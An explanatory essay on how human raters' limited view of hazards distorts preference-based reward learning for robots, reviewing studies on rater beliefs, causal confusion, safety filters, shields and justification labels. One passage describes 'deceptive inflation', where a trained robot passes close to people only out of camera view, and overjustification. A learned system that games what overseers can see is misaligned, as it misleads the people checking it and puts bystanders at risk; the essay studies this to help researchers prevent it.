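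The experiment provides little evidence about judging safety. Preferences between photographs, such as for warmer colours, have no right answer, so they can't show whether a rater would overlook a hazard. Ranking several robot videos at once would also be harder than ranking several photographs, because a rater has to remember how each robot moved.

The distinction between a tie and "I don't know" does carry over. "Equally safe" is a judgement about two robots, while "can't tell" means the clip doesn't show enough to judge. *HumanTracker* offers both answers and leaves out the "cannot compare" pairs when training its scoring model. Cao and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid ties when comparing robot arms.

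*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) combines a "not sure" option with a narrower question about driving. Raters say whether a planned path adds any threat compared with an expert driver's path. They have several camera views, a magnifier and data about the vehicle's motion, so the interface could help them see more as well as answer more consistently. The researchers found interface design crucial for "stable labels", though stable labels can still be wrong.

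A "can't tell" button is most useful if researchers follow up when raters press it, for example by showing the pair from another angle. But a rater who doesn't notice a problem, such as a collision, has no reason to press it, and the people who tested *FARPLS* had little idea of what they had missed.

Researchers can also avoid uncertain answers by choosing pairs of trajectories that are easier to tell apart. *DAPPER* (2025) describes a way to do this that improved label accuracy by about 20%. The labels came from the AI model GPT-5, so the figure may not apply to people. Leaving out pairs that look alike also loses information about safety, because some of them will differ in how much room the robot had to stop.

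### Telling raters what the robot can do

A clip of a car overtaking safely doesn't show how likely the car is to crash the next time it tries. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that raters supply this missing information from their own beliefs about the car. Their preference model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores each action by how well the rater expects this car to do afterwards. The regret model instead scores each action as if the car would drive perfectly from then on.

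Suppose overtaking earns 3 points for the time saved, a crash loses 50, and staying behind the slower car scores 0. Neither clip shows a crash.

| Rater's estimate of the chance of a crash | Expected score for overtaking | Chance of preferring the overtaking clip |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 − 1 = 2 | 88% |
| 10% | 3 − 5 = −2 | 12% |

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect choices. They showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car obeying the law and overtaking successfully. A second group saw a car drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

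People who had watched the crashes leaned more towards the cautious car than people who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was modest. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would lean more towards the cautious car about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

The result also depends on strict filtering. The researchers recruited 259 people, removed 113 after attention and quality checks, and analysed 46 per group. They used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, because they considered the rest unreliable. But the videos may have changed which pairs people felt confident about. If so, the remaining answers would cover different pairs in each group, and part of the difference between groups could come from the pairs rather than the raters'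 beliefs.

The video gave people a reason to think about risks outside the clips they were judging, which can matter as much for safety as the risks the clips show. It didn't give them a better view of the clips themselves. Whether it made their answers more accurate depends on whether the car they were rating drove like the one in the video, and the experiment didn't test that.

In a separate simulation without human raters, the researchers checked whether correct beliefs lead to better training. An agent had to cross a grid with cliffs, and some of its moves were random. A program played the rater and assumed a certain share of random moves when choosing between routes. These are the agent's average scores after training:

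| Random moves by the agent | Rater assumes none | Rater assumes the correct share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

A rater who wrongly assumed that the clumsier agents had perfect control sent them too close to the cliffs. Knowing how well the agents could control their moves helped slightly, but it made the result worse when 10% of moves were random. Correct beliefs therefore don't guarantee a better robot, even in a very simple world.

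Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a robot's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, or showing them how it currently behaves. They warn that researchers can manipulate raters with the same method by hiding failures. Showing only the crashes of a car that seldom crashes would also mislead raters, by making them too cautious. The fairest demonstration is a representative sample of the robot's recent runs, though a short sample will often miss rare but serious failures.

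## What does a robot learn when raters cannot see a safety difference?

If raters can't see a safety difference, their choices hardly depend on it, and a robot trained on those choices will learn to give it little weight. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows how large this effect can be. Like the corridor example, the extension is an illustration with invented numbers.

Give each property a weight and a share. The weight is how many points the rater would give one unit of the property if they saw it clearly. The share is how much of the difference between two clips reaches the rater. Then:

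P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−D)

D = sum over all properties of (share × weight × difference between A and B)

Suppose A is one unit safer than B, the rater gives safety a weight of 1, and the robots are otherwise alike.

| Share of the difference seen | Chance of preferring the safer robot | Comparisons needed to detect the preference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 37 |
| 50% | 62% | 130 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 3,100 |
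| 0% | 50% | No number is enough |

The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting the preference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which is roughly 1.96 / (P − 0.5)². Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots on about 700 answers per task. If the share were 10%, a test on 700 answers would miss the preference about three times in four, even if every pair differed by a full unit of safety.

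### Cannot see or does not care

Training recovers only the product of share and weight, as with attention in the model Merker and colleagues use. A weight of 1 with a share of 10% therefore looks the same as a weight of 0.1 with a share of 100%, and more answers from the same clips don't help to tell them apart.

Researchers could estimate how many raters see a safety difference by asking which of two robots came closer to the person and comparing the answers with the recorded positions. If 55% of raters answer correctly, and those who can't see the difference guess at random, then about 10% saw it.

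When raters miss part of a safety difference, the robot's behaviour can change much more than the raters' choices do. In the corridor, the close pass gains 2 points for time and loses 3 for closeness. If raters see 60% of the difference in closeness, the learned penalty is 1.8 points. Raters then choose the close pass 55% of the time, but a robot that maximises the learned reward takes it every time. The robot chooses the wide pass only if raters see more than two-thirds of the difference.

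Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for modelled raters who guess at whatever they can't observe and judge each trajectory by its expected value. If the same behaviour always produces the same view, training on unlimited comparisons leads to the behaviour that looks best to the raters.

When the behaviour raters like best isn't the best available, it has at least one of two faults. The first is deceptive inflation, where raters overrate the behaviour more than they would overrate the best one. For example, a robot might pass close to people only where the camera can't see. The second is overjustification, where the robot gives up some real performance to make a better impression, perhaps by taking an exaggerated detour in full view. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive, because training rewards what raters like.

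Lang and colleagues also show that researchers can sometimes recover the true values if they know how raters interpret what they see. In the invented model, this means dividing the learned weight by the share. After 3,100 comparisons, a learned weight of 0.1 has a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.17, so dividing by a share of 10% gives a weight between 0.3 and 1.7. If the true share is 20%, the correct weight is half as large. If the true share is zero, researchers cannot recover the weight from any amount of data.

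### When slowness gets the credit

Raters who can't see a safety difference may judge by something else that usually goes with it. Suppose a rater cares only about safety, at 1 point per unit, and not about speed. The rater sees a tenth of the safety difference and guesses the rest from speed, expecting a robot that is one unit slower to be 0.8 units safer. The choices then follow

D = 0.1 × difference in safety + 0.72 × difference in slowness

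because 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72. This rater seems to care about slowness seven times as much as safety.

| Pair | Would choose the slower robot if everything were visible | Actually chooses the slower robot |
|---|---|---|
| The slower robot is one unit safer | 73% | 69% |
| The slower robot is one unit less safe | 27% | 65% |

If slow robots are safer in most of the clips, the raters' answers look almost right. But they are wrong for pairs like robots A and B, where B is slower on average yet comes closer to a collision. A robot trained on these answers would learn to drive like B.

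A learned reward function can also credit the wrong property when nothing is hidden from the rater. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot arm tasks. No people took part. A computer labelled more than 50,000 pairs per task using the true score, and the learned reward functions predicted its answers on new pairs with 93% to 98% accuracy. The robots trained on them still did badly:

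| Task | Success when trained on the true score | Success when trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding a person | 99% | 60% |
| Scratching an itch | 97% | 1% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore rose as the spoon moved further back, rather than as it got close to the mouth, so the robot moved it towards the back of the person's head. The learned rewards also scored these failed robots above the successful ones, which shows that the rewards caused the failure, not the practice that followed.

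Tien and colleagues recommend training data that covers more situations. This should help in the feeding task because the computer that labelled the pairs had data on the mouth's position. It would help less when raters cannot see the safety difference. Even if researchers added many pairs in which the slower robot is less safe, raters who judge safety by speed would still choose the slower one.

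### Differences shrink as the robot improves

Early in training, the robot may fall over in one clip but not the other. Later, it looks competent in both, and the differences are smaller. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked 2,033 crowd workers to compare clips of a simulated two-legged figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label. For comparison, a computer labelled pairs by the task's built-in score.

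These are the average scores of the trained figures, as a percentage of what training directly on the built-in score achieved:

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the last round of questions, human labels | 59% | 56% | 40% |
| Until the last round of questions, computer labels | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| Afterwards, human labels | 61% | 80% | 53% |
| Afterwards, computer labels | 96% | 91% | 60% |

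Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide training less well once the behaviour is close to the target. This could be because small differences are hard to see, but raters also agreed with each other more in later rounds, which you wouldn't expect if they were guessing more. Raters may have agreed on something visible that the built-in score doesn't reward. In the published example, the figure that people had trained to walk was running.

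Agreement was also a poor way to choose training data. After the first round, the researchers trained the walking figure on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, and it did worse than with 100 random pairs (56% against 87%). The experiment didn't test safety, but it is a reason not to assume that raters who can help a robot get past its first crashes can also teach it how much room to leave.

### Displaying the property

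The simplest remedy is to show raters the number they can't see. This can be worthwhile even if it works imperfectly. In the invented model, raising the share from 10% to 50% cuts the comparisons needed from 3,100 to 130. Raters also still decide the trade-off, so researchers don't have to choose how many seconds of delay an extra half metre is worth.

The display could lead raters to give the property more weight than they would want on reflection, which would push the share above one. With a share of 1.5, the safer robot in the first example would win 82% of the time instead of 73%. In the corridor, the penalty for a close pass would rise from 3 points to 4.5, so the robot would take detours of up to 9 seconds, instead of 6, to avoid one.

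If the number measures safety well, a share of 1.5 usually does less harm than a share of 0.1, because it wastes time instead of removing the safety margin. But if researchers display mean speed, the overshoot worsens the error with robots A and B.

### Fixing limits by measurement

Researchers can also use measurements to rule out unacceptable behaviour, and ask raters only about what remains. In the corridor, they could exclude every pass closer than half a metre. Raters who can't see the gap could then no longer teach the robot to pass at 40 centimetres, though they could still teach it to pass at 51. A robot that gets little reward for keeping its distance and saves time by going straight will tend to pass right at the limit, so the limit has to be acceptable as everyday behaviour, not just as a rare worst case.

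Dance and Choi (2020), of Naver Labs Europe, a research laboratory, came close to this with a robot that delivers drinks in a café. They first trained one navigation program in simulation that could follow many different settings. Raters then helped choose seven of them:

- the highest speed and acceleration, both for driving and for turning (four settings)
- the shortest acceptable time to collision with a moving person or robot
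- the penalty for going below that time
- the penalty for an emergency stop.

A navigation expert gave a lower and an upper bound for each setting, and the program searched only between them. Five people answered 20 comparisons each. The same five then watched pairs of videos of the real robot, one with the chosen settings and one with random settings within the bounds. They preferred the chosen settings in 28 of 30 pairs.

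That is a strong result for so few questions, but it doesn't show that people could judge time to collision. All seven settings changed together, and the visible ones, such as top speed, could explain the whole preference. If raters couldn't see the effect of the time-to-collision setting, its final value would be largely arbitrary, or would depend on how the setting affected the robot's speed. The expert's bounds limited how bad that value could be. The test also didn't compare the chosen settings with the expert's best guess.

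The speed and acceleration settings were hard limits, but the robot only lost points for going below the minimum time to collision. Dance and Choi note that it is very difficult to impose a hard limit through a reward function. A developer who wanted to guarantee a minimum time to collision would need a separate program to block or change dangerous commands.

### When preferences move the limit

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used such a program on a four-legged robot walking between stationary obstacles. The robot's ordinary controller proposes a speed and a turning rate, and a safety filter changes them as little as possible to keep the robot clear. For a robot heading straight at an obstacle, the rule is approximately

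highest permitted speed = α × margin − buffers

The margin is the distance left before contact, minus a fixed allowance for facing the obstacle. A higher α lets the robot slow down later. The buffers account for imperfect walking and errors in locating obstacles.

Researchers can calculate buffers that in theory guarantee safety in the worst case, but in simulation, settings based on such a calculation kept the robot safe and stopped it making progress. Cosner and colleagues therefore let a user tune the filter. In each round, the user watched the robot with three new settings, compared them, and labelled each safe or unsafe. The program then avoided settings that it predicted the user would label unsafe. The tuning took 30 rounds in simulation, 7 with the real robot in a laboratory and 3 on grass.

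The last column follows from the simplified rule and the published settings:

| Preferred setting after | α | Buffers | Margin at which the robot must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3 | 1.1 m/s | 37 cm |
| Laboratory | 4 | 1.0 m/s | 25 cm |
| Grass | 5 | 0.5 m/s | 10 cm |

The required margin shrank at every stage, and the final α was the highest value the researchers allowed. The small margin may have been reasonable for a robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, because a large margin can leave it stuck in front of a gap. But we would also expect this result from a user who sees progress more easily than a few centimetres of clearance. The preferred settings in simulation got the robot through with what Cosner and colleagues call "only minor safety violations". They had recorded the margins, so they could have shown them to the user. Doing so in a new experiment would help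 show which explanation is right.

Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use people's ratings to set the limit itself. A shield is a program that restricts which actions a robot can take. The robot trains with one shield, people watch examples of what it has learned, and the shield is adjusted for the next round based on their feedback. The researchers ran two user studies with a mobile robot moving around people. They also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander. Pek says in a lecture about the method, *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback* (2022), that simulated humans gave the feedback in that test.

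For the mobile robot, the shield sets a minimum distance to people. Viewers rate the examples on a scale from "very unsafe" to "very safe", and the program combines their ratings with its previous estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the previous estimate is 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2, and ten samples of what people want average 0.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3. The new minimum is

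(0.5 / 0.2² + 10 × 0.8 / 0.3²) / (1 / 0.2² + 10 / 0.3²) ≈ 0.74 metres

In the lander test, the shield still reached the right value when half the simulated feedback was random, although it took longer. But if a camera angle makes every gap look 20 centimetres wider than it is, the shield will enforce a minimum distance that is too short. Marta and colleagues describe their goal as perceived safety, and viewers' impressions are the right thing to measure for that purpose. A developer who also wants to prevent injuries needs a second minimum distance that ratings can't lower.

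### Asking for reasons

Researchers can ask whether safety was the reason for a choice, instead of removing it from the comparison. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues tested this in a 2026 conference paper, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, using a simulated racing car seen from above. A person watched two short clips and said whether each was safe, which mainly meant that the car stayed off the grass. The person stated a preference only if both were safe.

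The answers became target probabilities for the Bradley–Terry formula. An ordinary preference had a target of 75%, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3 (about 1.1). A choice between a safe clip and an unsafe one had a target of 100%, which pushes the scores as far apart as training allows. The reward function therefore separates safe from unsafe driving more strongly than fast from slow.

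One person answered 500 questions, at about 8 seconds each. The car trained with reasons spent less time on the grass than a car trained on preferences alone (p = 0.02), but it had a lower overall score (p = 0.006), partly because it slowed down for bends. A second person answered the same questions and disagreed with the first on 2% of the safety-critical ones and 23% of the rest. The car trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass.

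Grass is easy to see from above, so the experiment provides little evidence about hidden hazards, but the researchers did test the effect of wrong answers. Corrupting 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips did little harm. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the car tolerated error rates of up to 10% to some extent, but failed at higher rates. A rater who can't see a hazard makes the second kind of error, by calling both clips safe and then choosing the faster one.

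Raters' reasons may be more useful for finding out what they noticed. Suppose one rater in ten sees the close pass in the corridor, 73% of those raters prefer the wide pass, and everyone else guesses. The whole group then splits about 52 to 48, and detecting a preference takes about 3,700 comparisons. If the raters who saw the close pass mention it in their reasons, 370 comparisons are enough, because about 37 of them will come from those raters. In practice, this method would probably overestimate the 73%, because raters who chose the wide pass have more reason to mention the close one. Asking every rater the factual question about distance avoids that problem.

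Letting people decide when to comment can also help. In Coroiu and colleagues' virtual workshop, some participants answered a prompt after every third delivery, while others opened the feedback window themselves. The second group gave fewer answers (about 5 each, compared with 9), but a larger share were negative (22% compared with 7%), and their answers matched later questionnaire ratings of perceived safety much better. There was only weak evidence that their answers also matched time to collision better. Voluntary comments therefore seem to be a good guide to perceived safety, but people can't report a danger they didn't notice.

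### Who chooses the measurements?

Measured limits aren't neutral either, because somebody has to choose what to measure and where to set the limit. A limit on time to collision doesn't restrict a robot that follows half a metre behind a person at the same speed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a project from Stanford University, gives two reasons for having people flag unsafe behaviour: user-defined constraints can miss unusual cases, and safety can be subjective.

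Part of the reply is that physics narrows the choice. A robot driving straight at a standing person can stop in time only if

time to collision ≥ reaction time + speed / (2 × braking)

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 0.55 seconds at 0.5 metres per second and 1.05 seconds at 1.5. A fixed limit of 1 second is longer than necessary at the lower speed and slightly too short at the higher one, regardless of what people prefer in a survey. How much extra time to allow for a wet floor, or for a person who steps forward, can't be calculated from the formula and is a judgement about acceptable risk. The people who will share the corridor with the robot have a good claim to take part in that judgement.

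Learning everything from preferences still involves such judgements, because the camera angle, clip length and caption also determine how much each hazard counts. Nobody has to write those judgements down or defend them, though. People can criticise a written limit and show what it leaves out by flagging behaviour that it allows. A written limit is also easier to correct. If researchers raise it from 1 second to 1.5, they can check every recorded trajectory against the new value straight away. Researchers who rely on preferences and discover that the camera hid the gap have to show raters new clips and collect the answers again.
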